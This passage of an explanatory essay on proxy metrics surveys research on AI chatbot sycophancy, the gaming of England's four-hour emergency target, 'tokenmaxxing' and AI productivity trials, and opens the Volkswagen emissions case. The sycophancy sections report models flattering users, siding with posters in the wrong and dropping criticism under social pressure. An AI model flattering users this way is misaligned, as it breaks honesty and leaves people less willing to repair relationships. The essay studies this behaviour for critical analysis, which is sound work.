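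More recent work suggests that much of the behaviour arises earlier in training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers before they train it on preferences. By the end of the imitation stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

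In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of open models. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. This conflicts with Yang and colleagues' results on a similar test, where text-prediction models often gave in. The difference may be due to the tests, because text-prediction models often produce garbled replies that are hard to score. Neither study suggests that preference training is the only source of sycophancy.

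Ratings could still have had an indirect influence, since larger models that had been through preference training wrote some of the example answers. These studies also do little to undermine OpenAI's explanation of the April update, because GPT-4o had already been through the earlier stages when it suddenly became worse.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

Flattery is a particular risk when someone asks for advice about a quarrel, because the chatbot gets only one side of the story. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*), Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on such questions, including 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that each of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

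The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the example of someone who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked if that was all right. The top reply on Reddit explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. That version of GPT-4o was from November 2024, so the April update did not create the problem.

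Across all their questions, Cheng and colleagues report that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On general advice questions, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, which would put the models at about 87%. These rates include only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave such an answer to 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, so clear approvals made up much less than 87% of all its answers.

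The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot approved of their behaviour rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where willingness to repair the relationship was 21–28% lower.

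Participants nevertheless rated the approving answers 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. A company that relied on ratings or return visits would therefore have preferred the chatbot that made people less willing to reconcile.

These results probably overstate the effect of ordinary flattery. In its live experiment, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint) compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A balanced adviser might have had results anywhere between the two. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

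Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, instead compared people who consulted a chatbot with people who did not. Their 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments, public policy and sharing money. Each first stated a leaning, and the chatbot gave 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it. Even so, among participants with opposite leanings, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. The chatbot also made people more accurate on questions that had a correct answer. A biased adviser can evidently still be useful if it supplies facts and objections that people had not considered.

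Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic removed most of this convergence, but it did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Participants also found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding, because people may well prefer approval to condemnation without wanting ever more of it. Flattery could also do more harm in quarrels, which are more personal than investment decisions.

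### The case for listening to users

Users notice faults that developers miss. Their complaints exposed the flattery in the April update within a weekend, after OpenAI's own tests had missed it. Unlike thumbs ratings, complaints come with reasons, and people can make them after seeing the same flattery many times. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a company could use negative ratings to find faults without rewarding a model for every thumbs-up. Some users, though, will press thumbs-down when a model rightly disagrees with them.

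A company that overrides its users' ratings is deciding for itself what is good for them. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 despite protests from people who preferred it. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day. Researchers may also be too quick to decide for users. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) objects that studies of sycophancy do not evaluate how people perceive the answers that researchers label sycophantic.

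This argument is stronger for tone than for substance. A user is the best judge of whether she likes a warm reply, but she can like it without knowing whether the advice is sound. OpenAI now lets people choose among several personalities, which could satisfy different tastes without rewarding agreement for everyone. That works only if a friendlier setting doesn't make the model less likely to disagree.

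### New release tests and current models

After the April failure, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behaviour problems, including deception and hallucination, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against a model is testers' impressions. It said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Under these rules, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update. But OpenAI set the rules itself, and it still has to decide when an impression is serious enough to outweigh good test results.

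Leading models now do much better on the kinds of test Sharma and colleagues used in 2023. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four recent models on similar questions and found no sycophantic answers in 22 of 24 combinations of model, question type and prompting method. It concludes that the test is now too easy to distinguish between these models.

Subtler pressure still makes models less critical. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) asked four models about a dementia-care measure that risked deceiving people, and scored their answers out of 7 for how critically they assessed the measure. As the questions put more social pressure on the models to approve, GPT-5's average score fell from 7.0 to 4.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.2 to 3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 5.4 to 1.6. Mistral Large's fell from 6.0 to 0.2, which means it raised almost none of the concerns that a careful adviser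 would.

Newer models are not reliably less sycophantic than older ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's Gemini models became modestly more sycophantic between versions 2.0 and 2.5, then returned to about the earlier level in version 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024.

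These comparisons may not match what people see in a chat app, because researchers often query models through an API, a connection for software developers. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that the same model's sycophancy can differ between an API and a chat app.

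## Efficiency: the four-hour limit in English emergency departments

A hospital can record to the minute how long a patient stays in its emergency department, but it is much harder to measure how much the visit helped. In the early 2000s the British government made length of stay a main test of emergency care in England. Hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS), the tax-funded health system, had to admit, transfer or discharge a set share of patients within four hours of arrival. That share started at 90%, according to *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care*, and rose to 98% in December 2004.

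This target measures only speed. A department does better on it by misdiagnosing a patient and sending them home after three hours than by treating them well in five. But patients consistently value short waits, and by 2000 newspapers were regularly criticising emergency departments, according to National Health Executive, a magazine for health managers. Better measures were also scarce. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) explains that the NHS could adjust death rates for how ill patients were, but only for a few procedures, such as adult heart surgery. An unadjusted death rate would penalise hospitals that took sicker patients.

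The government put heavy pressure on hospitals to meet the target. From 2001 it published yearly star ratings of NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, and managers with poor results risked public criticism or dismissal. Trusts that met the target early received extra money for investment, and in later years those that missed it paid fines. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that in 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target in a given week lost about $300 for each late patient, while the average payment for treating a patient was $140. Hospitals installed software that warned doctors when a patient was approaching the limit, and most employed people to track how long patients had been there.

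### Shorter waits and evidence of gaming

The share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004, even though attendance rose. Official figures for 2004–05 put 96% of stays within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported such a short stay. Patients can misremember, but their reports also improved, from 69% two years earlier.

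The Nuffield Trust's *Fact or Fiction?* points out that the NHS also received much more money in these years, so the target was not the only possible cause. Waits for planned operations allow a better comparison, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

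Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming, which by their definition includes "hitting the target and missing the point". The best documented sign is bunching, an unusual concentration of departures close to the four-hour limit. Straight Statistics' *Whiling away the hours in A&E* describes a large spike near the limit in the national figures for 2007–08. Some trusts had no spike because they dealt with most patients well before the deadline, while others dealt with a substantial proportion in the last ten minutes.

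Official inspectors found that some hospitals kept patients in queues of ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. At one trust, they found that staff had put trolleys in hallways and counted them as "beds", which satisfied a separate 12-hour limit on waiting for a bed. In surveys by the British Medical Association, doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance.

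Other claims rest on press reports. Reason's *Queue Up* (2008) repeats The Guardian's report that thousands of seriously ill patients had waited in ambulances. Bevan and Hood cite a newspaper story that blamed a teenager's death on a two-hour ambulance delay, but they say only that queues outside hospitals may have caused such delays. More recently, Galloway's *The four-hour A&E target is a sham* accused hospitals of gaming their March figures.

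Nobody could tell how common gaming was because the government did not systematically audit the figures hospitals supplied. Bevan and Hood relied on scattered inspections and surveys. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, used data from all 155 hospital trusts and found large improvements between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of the side effects critics had predicted. This makes it less likely that gaming explained most of the improvement, though it does not disprove what inspectors saw at particular hospitals.

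Falsification seems to have been rare in emergency departments. It was more common in the ambulance service, where inspectors found that a third of trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under an eight-minute limit. Gruber and colleagues checked emergency records by looking at the last digits of waiting times, which should be spread about evenly from 0 to 9 if nobody has altered them. The pattern suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of the times. In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, which would be odd if they could easily rewrite the times.

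### Estimating what would have happened without the target

If the recorded times are mostly accurate, the bunching means that many patients did leave just before four hours. They may have received the same care sooner, or doctors may have made hasty decisions to meet the target. Gruber and colleagues tried to find out which, using 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They had no reliable records from before the target and no exempt English hospitals for comparison, so they used the bunching to estimate what would have happened without the target.

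The researchers first counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval. They then fitted a smooth curve to the intervals that the target was unlikely to have affected, those before three hours and after 6 hours 40 minutes. They extended the curve across the intervals in between to estimate how many patients would have left in each one without the target. They chose the upper limit so that the surplus of departures before four hours, compared with the curve, matched the shortfall afterwards.

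The average visit was 7 minutes shorter than the curve implied. The reduction was 21 minutes for patients in the affected range and 59 minutes for those whose visits the target brought under four hours.

Measuring the effect on treatment takes another step, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Moving some of them forward raises the share of admissions before four hours even if doctors treat everybody exactly as before. The researchers therefore calculated the rate to expect from this change in the mix of patients alone:

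expected rate = (share who would have left by then anyway × their rate) + (share moved forward × rate for late leavers)

Suppose 100 patients leave between three and four hours. Without the target, 60 of them would have left then and 40 would have left later. If hospitals would have admitted 30% of the first group and 50% of the second, the expected admission rate is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38%. If they admit 42%, the target has caused the extra 4 points. The researchers estimated the rates for each group with the same kind of smooth curve, and repeated the calculation for tests, costs and deaths.

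| Outcome for affected patients | Estimated effect of the target | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the department | 21 minutes shorter | −8% |
| Tests in the department | 0.1 more per patient | +5% |
| Admission to a ward | 4.6 percentage points more | +12% |
| Length of hospital stay, number of procedures | no significant change | – |
| Cost of care over 30 days | about $129 more | +5% |
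| Deaths within 30 days | 0.4 percentage points fewer | −14% |

The rows on admissions and hospital stays support the critics. Admitting a patient to a ward stops the four-hour clock, and hospitals admitted more people without giving them noticeably more treatment. Gruber and colleagues conclude that many of these admissions were "placeholders" to avoid breaching the limit. Doctors would otherwise have sent home about three-quarters of the extra patients admitted.

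Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), or about one for every 250 affected patients (0.4 percentage points). Earlier research had found only weak and inconsistent evidence that the target reduced deaths. After a year the relative fall was only about 3%, mostly because many more patients had died by then. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports a one-year death rate of 8.7% instead of 9%, a fall of 0.3 points, so most of the early benefit lasted. That implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone, at a cost broadly in line with what the NHS accepts for other treatments.

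### How far to trust the estimate

The method assumes that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours. If doctors had made these patients wait while getting others out within four hours, the estimate would overstate the time saved. To test this, the researchers checked whether new arrivals waited longer when many existing patients were close to the limit. Arrivals who would normally have stayed between three and four hours did wait longer, so doctors were diverting attention to people near the deadline. But the researchers found no such effect on arrivals who would normally have left sooner. The results also changed little when they started the affected range anywhere from 160 to 200 minutes.

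The method also assumes that the patients moved forward were typical of everyone who would have stayed beyond four hours. If doctors had hurried the healthier ones through, deaths among patients who left before four hours would look low even if speed saved nobody. The researchers tested this on characteristics that the target cannot change, such as age and arrival by ambulance, and found no significant difference. Patients moved forward did have slightly worse medical histories, which would tend to hide a fall in deaths. Doctors also had little chance to pick healthier patients, because a typical department had only three or four patients near the limit at once and about as many doctors.

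These checks make the result credible but cannot prove it. The recorded characteristics predict deaths poorly, so doctors could still have selected patients by something they saw at the bedside that was not recorded.

The estimate also leaves out the effects of the money and reorganisation that came with the target, because it compares the same hospitals, with the same staff and computers, with and without the target in the short run. It would also miss harm to anyone whose ambulance came late because it was queueing outside a hospital, or whose operation a manager cancelled. The recorded wait begins when a patient enters the department, so it excludes time spent in an ambulance outside.

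### Why a gamed target could still save lives

Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have reduced deaths. To separate the two effects, Gruber and colleagues compared 36 groups of diagnoses. The target shortened waits most for the most serious conditions. Deaths also fell most in these groups, although their admissions rose no more than those of other groups. The researchers then compared days when the wards were full with quieter days. On full days the target produced fewer extra admissions but shortened waits by about as much, and deaths fell by a similar amount.

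Both comparisons suggest that speed explains the reduction. In their summary for VoxEU, the researchers acknowledge that this does not prove cause and effect, but they consider the evidence strong. Most of the reduction was among patients with conditions known to benefit from rapid treatment. The people who gained most were therefore seriously ill patients who would otherwise have waited a long time. Many of the patients hospitals admitted as placeholders probably gained little.

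A doctor who moves a patient at 3 hours 55 minutes only to meet the limit may still help the patient, because delay is harmful. The extra questions in the classroom example probably had no direct benefit of this kind. Bunching is good evidence that people are responding to a target, but their response can serve the goal even when their motive is to avoid a fine.

Shorter waits do not help if a hospital shifts the delay to patients whose waits nobody measures. Bevan and Hood describe an eye department that met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The tests on early leavers suggest that emergency departments did not shorten some patients' waits by delaying others within the department.

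### The target since 2010

The coalition government elected in 2010 lowered the threshold from 98% to 95%. It also announced that measures of patient outcomes and safety would replace the target, according to *Lessons from the 4-hour standard in England for Australia*, but the target survived. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that the NHS last met the 95% standard over a full year in 2013–14. The share of patients within the four-hour limit fell to 70.8% in 2022–23 and had risen to 74.9% by 2025–26. The official standard is still 95%, but NHS England, which runs the service, has set lower interim targets since 2023, most recently 85% by 2028–29.

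NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS* (September 2026) reported that a record number of patients had spent less than four hours in emergency departments that summer. Attendance was also at a record high, so the share was only about 75%, and 1.8 million visits took longer. The 75% figure also overstates how well the largest departments performed, because it includes minor injury units, which are much faster.

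The four-hour measure also leaves out how far patients exceed the limit. A five-hour wait and a 12-hour wait both count as misses, so a manager who cares only about the target has reason to prioritise patients who can still meet it. The share of patients who wait at least 12 hours has tripled since before the pandemic, according to the National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*. These patients are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who wait two hours, though this may be partly because sicker people stay longer.

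*Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* describes a 2019 review for NHS England that proposed several new standards, including the average wait. An average has no cut-off, so every hour counts, but it can also conceal long waits. The average is three hours in a department where every patient stays three hours, and also in one where 90% stay two hours and 10% stay twelve. On the four-hour target, the first would score 100% and the second 90%. The King's Fund, a health think tank, made a similar objection using four imaginary departments with the same average but very different problems. The Nuffield Trust would keep the four-hour figure but give equal importance to other measures, such as the time until treatment begins, and test new indicators in randomised trials.

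NHS England was still planning to abolish the target when Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, argued for keeping it because long waits kill. A study of more than 5 million patients in England found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for a ward bed, according to Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*. This is a good reason to limit delay, but it does not show that four hours is a better limit than five. Gruber and colleagues' results come from a period when hospitals were close to meeting the target, and it may not have the same effect now that a quarter of patients wait longer than four hours.

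## Efficiency: counting the AI use and speed of programmers

In 2026 many software companies tried to judge efficiency by the number of tokens each programmer used. Unlike the waiting time measured by the four-hour limit, which patients cared about, this number has no value of its own. A token is a small piece of text that an AI model reads or writes, about three-quarters of a word, and AI companies often charge business customers by the token. A question of one or two sentences takes about 30 tokens. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, can use millions because it reads files, writes code, runs it and reads the results.

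Tokens are an input, like electricity, but managers came to treat them as a sign of output per hour. They wanted to know whether AI was making programmers more productive, and token use was already recorded for each person, whereas the value of a week's programming is hard to measure. Someone who used a lot of tokens was probably running several agents at once, and several agents ought to finish more work in an hour than one person. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive", according to Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*.

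Even if Bosworth was right about this engineer, high token use may be a result of skill more than a cause of productivity. An excellent engineer has more work worth giving to agents, much as the curious students in the classroom example had more questions to ask. Using as many tokens would not give a colleague the same skill. Huang also had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that process the tokens.

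### Token leaderboards

In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta's staff were competing on an internal leaderboard of AI token use. An employee had built it independently and called it "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. It covered more than 85,000 people, displayed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". People soon called this kind of competition "tokenmaxxing".

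Meta's staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. That is more than 500 million words each, so agents must have read and written nearly all of them. The top user accounted for 281 billion tokens, roughly 400 times the average. Munis calculates that this could have cost over $1.4 million at a list price of $5 per million tokens, though a customer as large as Meta probably pays less.

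These totals do not show how much of the use was wasteful. The best evidence on that comes from interviews by Gergely Orosz in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Engineers at Meta told him that the people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, and one blamed some service failures on carelessly generated code. A Microsoft engineer who was worried about job security admitted asking AI questions that the documentation already answered, having it build prototypes only to throw them away, and giving it jobs that would have been much faster by hand. Salesforce showed its programmers a minimum expected spend, at one point $100 on one tool and $70 on another. Some met it by asking AI to build products unrelated to their work, and many looked up their colleagues' spending to stay slightly above average.

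Meta's leaderboard disappeared two days after the news broke. According to a notice on the page, this was because someone had shared the leaderboard's data outside the company. Meta told Munis that the employee had removed it without being asked to by the company.

Amazon's leaderboard, KiroRank, ran until 29 May. According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, staff had given agents unnecessary tasks to improve their rank. A senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Amazon replied that a group of employees had created the board and that it was never an official tool. In its internal announcement, Amazon said the board had closed because it had achieved its aim of encouraging people to use AI. Several employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost.

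According to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), Amazon had told employees that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but some believed that managers were watching anyway. One of the people who admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated did it after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. A company can evidently put heavy pressure on employees to raise a proxy metric without formally rewarding them for it.

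Engineering managers had little faith in the measure. In a survey described in LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026), 58% of respondents said that their organisation measured AI's impact by token use, nearly as many considered this ineffective for judging real value, and only 19% rated tokenmaxxing as effective. In LeadDev's *The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026), 26% of the 591 engineering leaders surveyed reported major productivity gains but only 31% measured them, so many organisations were apparently counting tokens because they had no better measure.

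### The case for a leaderboard

If the goal is to get people to try a new tool, a count of its use is a much better proxy. DORA, a research programme on software teams, found that about 30% of developers trust AI's output little or not at all. Writing for DORA in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, Conaway (2026) accepts that a leaderboard can persuade such people to experiment and can identify skilled users who could teach the others, but thinks the harms outweigh these benefits. For example, some developers reportedly kept their best prompts secret to stay ahead of their colleagues, which undermines the learning that the leaderboard was meant to encourage.

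Shopify, which makes software for online shops, had a better experience. It introduced a leaderboard in 2025, when AI tools were weaker and programmers were still finding out what they could do. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, talked to the biggest spenders about what they were building, so anyone using tokens for show risked an awkward conversation. The company later renamed the board a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. If someone's spending jumped within a day, it also cut off their access until they confirmed the spending was deliberate. This caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's own systems. Thawar is describing his own programme, but his account fits the distinction between using a number to decide what to ask about and treating it as the answer.

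A long-serving Meta engineer offered Gergely Orosz a more surprising defence. The engineer suspected that Meta wanted records of people working with AI to train its next coding model, but admitted that nobody had said so. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's account that one employee built the board independently. Records of people inventing pointless tasks would also presumably be less useful for training than records of real work.

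### From maximising tokens to minimising them

By summer, companies had gone from encouraging AI use to limiting it. In June Meta told about 6,000 staff that it would track spending in real time and set budgets and limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026). Just weeks earlier, it had pushed employees to adopt AI tools, according to The Information. In the memo, Meta warned that internal use was on course to cost billions in 2026 (The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*). Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month, according to Rogelberg's *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (2026). AT&T began limiting some employees' access to a coding assistant, according to Bratton and Holmes's *AT&T Throttles Some Employees’ AI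 Usage as ‘Tokenminimizing’ Arrives*.

A small AI bill is easier to defend than a large one, but it is also a proxy for efficient work. If a programmer whose time costs $100 an hour spends two hours on a job that an agent would have done properly for $20, she uses fewer tokens but costs her employer an extra $180. Uber's cap comes to $18,000 a year and Huang's rule would have an engineer paid $500,000 spend about 14 times as much, but neither figure depends on what the tokens produce.

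*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) tested Huang's rule by simulating teams of people and agents. The cheapest teams often spent more than half as much on tokens as on developers when projects moved fast, agents were capable and bugs were cheap to fix, and often spent less than half as much under the opposite conditions. Token spending relative to developer costs was highest under the most pessimistic assumptions about the agents, and those teams were cheaper than people working without agents in less than half of the scenarios. A high token count can therefore mean that agents are performing poorly. The paper recommends measuring the total cost of each delivered feature, including the bugs that reach users. This measure is closer to the goal, but someone still has to decide what counts as a feature and whether anyone needed it.

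### METR's trials of time saved

Time saved seems a more direct measure of efficiency than tokens, but programmers are poor judges of it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR tested this. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects where they had worked for five years on average. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they could not make AI look productive by splitting one job into three.

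Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it instructing the AI, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their error was specifically about AI. Some found the work less tiring with AI, which may have made it feel faster, but the evidence for this is unclear.

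The result applies to developers who mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large and old with strict standards, which left little room for an assistant to help. The sample was also small, and within the margin of error the increase in time could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and they submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the new recruits was 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect, but METR thinks AI probably saved more time than it estimated.

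The problem was that developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without. Suppose AI halves the time for four of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six. It saves 20% overall, but a trial whose developers withhold those four tasks will show no saving.

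METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. Some developers ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken. METR therefore decided to change the design, and has considered shorter trials with higher pay, giving everyone the same tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. The last option would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would probably drive away even more of those who rely on AI.

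The 19% slowdown is not a reliable estimate for today's tools. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and coding models have improved greatly since then. AI now probably speeds up many programmers, but neither trial shows by how much.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Because trials have become difficult, companies rely heavily on asking people how much time they save. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median reported increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

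The gap makes sense if AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would otherwise have taken ten. Measured by time spent on the task, she has saved nine hours. But if the dashboard is worth only half an hour of her ordinary work, she would never have built it by hand, and she is half an hour worse off. In another exercise, METR (2026) estimated from January records of seven of its own staff that a coding agent made the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR treated this as a rough upper limit on the productivity gain and thought the true gain was substantially lower.

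The answers about value may be inflated too. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results for two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also over-represent AI enthusiasts.

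Some of the time AI saves may benefit employees but not their employer, for example by letting them go home earlier. Rogelberg reports a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 employees in which 42% said that regular AI use saved them about a day a week. Half of respondents said they did not spend the saved time on other strategic projects.

### More merged changes without more progress

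Companies can avoid self-reports by counting what programmers produce. Lines of code are the oldest such count and among the easiest to inflate. In METR's 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected a task to take. Since the tasks took 19% longer with AI, they wrote roughly 24% more code per hour worked. A manager who counted lines would have seen an improvement even though tasks took longer on average. Some of the extra code may have added useful functionality, but Becker and colleagues point out that AI can also produce longer code that does the same thing.

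Many studies and companies instead count merged changes, which are changes accepted into a project's code. LeadDev's *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers merged 67% more changes per person per day after adopting the company's coding agent. This could reflect a large gain in productivity, depending on what happens before and after the merge.

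Suppose a team of five works 200 hours a week. AI cuts the time to write a change from seven hours to four, but each review takes four hours instead of three because reviewers have to check code that nobody on the team wrote. More faults also get through, so the team has to merge further changes to fix them.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to write a change | 7 | 4 |
| Hours to review it | 3 | 4 |
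| Changes merged per week | 20 | 25 |
| Repairs to earlier changes | 2 | 7 |
| New improvements | 18 | 18 |

The team merges 25% more changes, and its programmers can truthfully report saving three hours on each one. Yet it still delivers 18 improvements a week, and it now pays for tokens as well. If repairs had stayed at 10% of all changes, the team would have delivered 22.5 improvements a week, a real gain of 25%.

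Evidence from real projects supports the direction of these effects more than their size. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) found 2.4% more rework in open-source projects that used an AI assistant, after allowing for the number of changes. That alone is far too little to cancel a 25% gain. The added review work may be larger. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted an AI reviewer, maintainers handled 10% more changes and 14% more comments on each, or about 25% more comments in total.

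A team can also raise its count of merged changes by reviewing less. If the team in the example spent one hour on each review instead of four, it could merge 40 changes a week. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a company that ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The review load rose accordingly, and AI largely replaced human reviewers. This may work if the AI reviews well enough, but the number of merged changes would rise even if it didn't.

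One remedy is to count failures alongside merges. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) also tracks how many changes developers undo within 30 days. It counts a change as undone if a later change has "revert" in its title and refers to the original. This method leaves out repairs made under any other title, so it could miss most of the seven weekly repairs in the example.

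## Compliance: diesel cars that passed the emissions test

A regulator has to decide whether to approve a new model of car before the public has driven it, and can't track millions of cars afterwards. So it tests a few examples and treats a pass as evidence that the model is safe enough to sell. Every vehicle sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it meets the limits on air pollution, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by California's air regulator, CARB.

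Diesel engines burn fuel at high temperatures with plenty of air, so nitrogen and oxygen combine to form nitrogen oxides (NOx). These gases mostly endanger people outside the car. They irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles, which contribute to early deaths from heart and lung disease.

Regulators traditionally measured NOx in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds, called a driving cycle, and instruments analysed the exhaust. The cycle Europe used until 2017 lasted just under 20 minutes, covered 11 km and averaged about 34 km/h. Fixed conditions make the test repeatable and fair between makers, since a car can't fail because of a headwind or a steep hill. But they also mean that engineers know exactly when the car has to be clean. Controlling NOx costs money and can increase fuel use or wear on parts, so a maker has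 a reason to run the controls fully during the test and less at other times.

### Volkswagen's software

The evidence against Volkswagen came from a small research project. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. According to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

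For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on varied routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. But when the researchers tested the two Volkswagens on rollers at California's laboratory, both emitted about half the limit or less.

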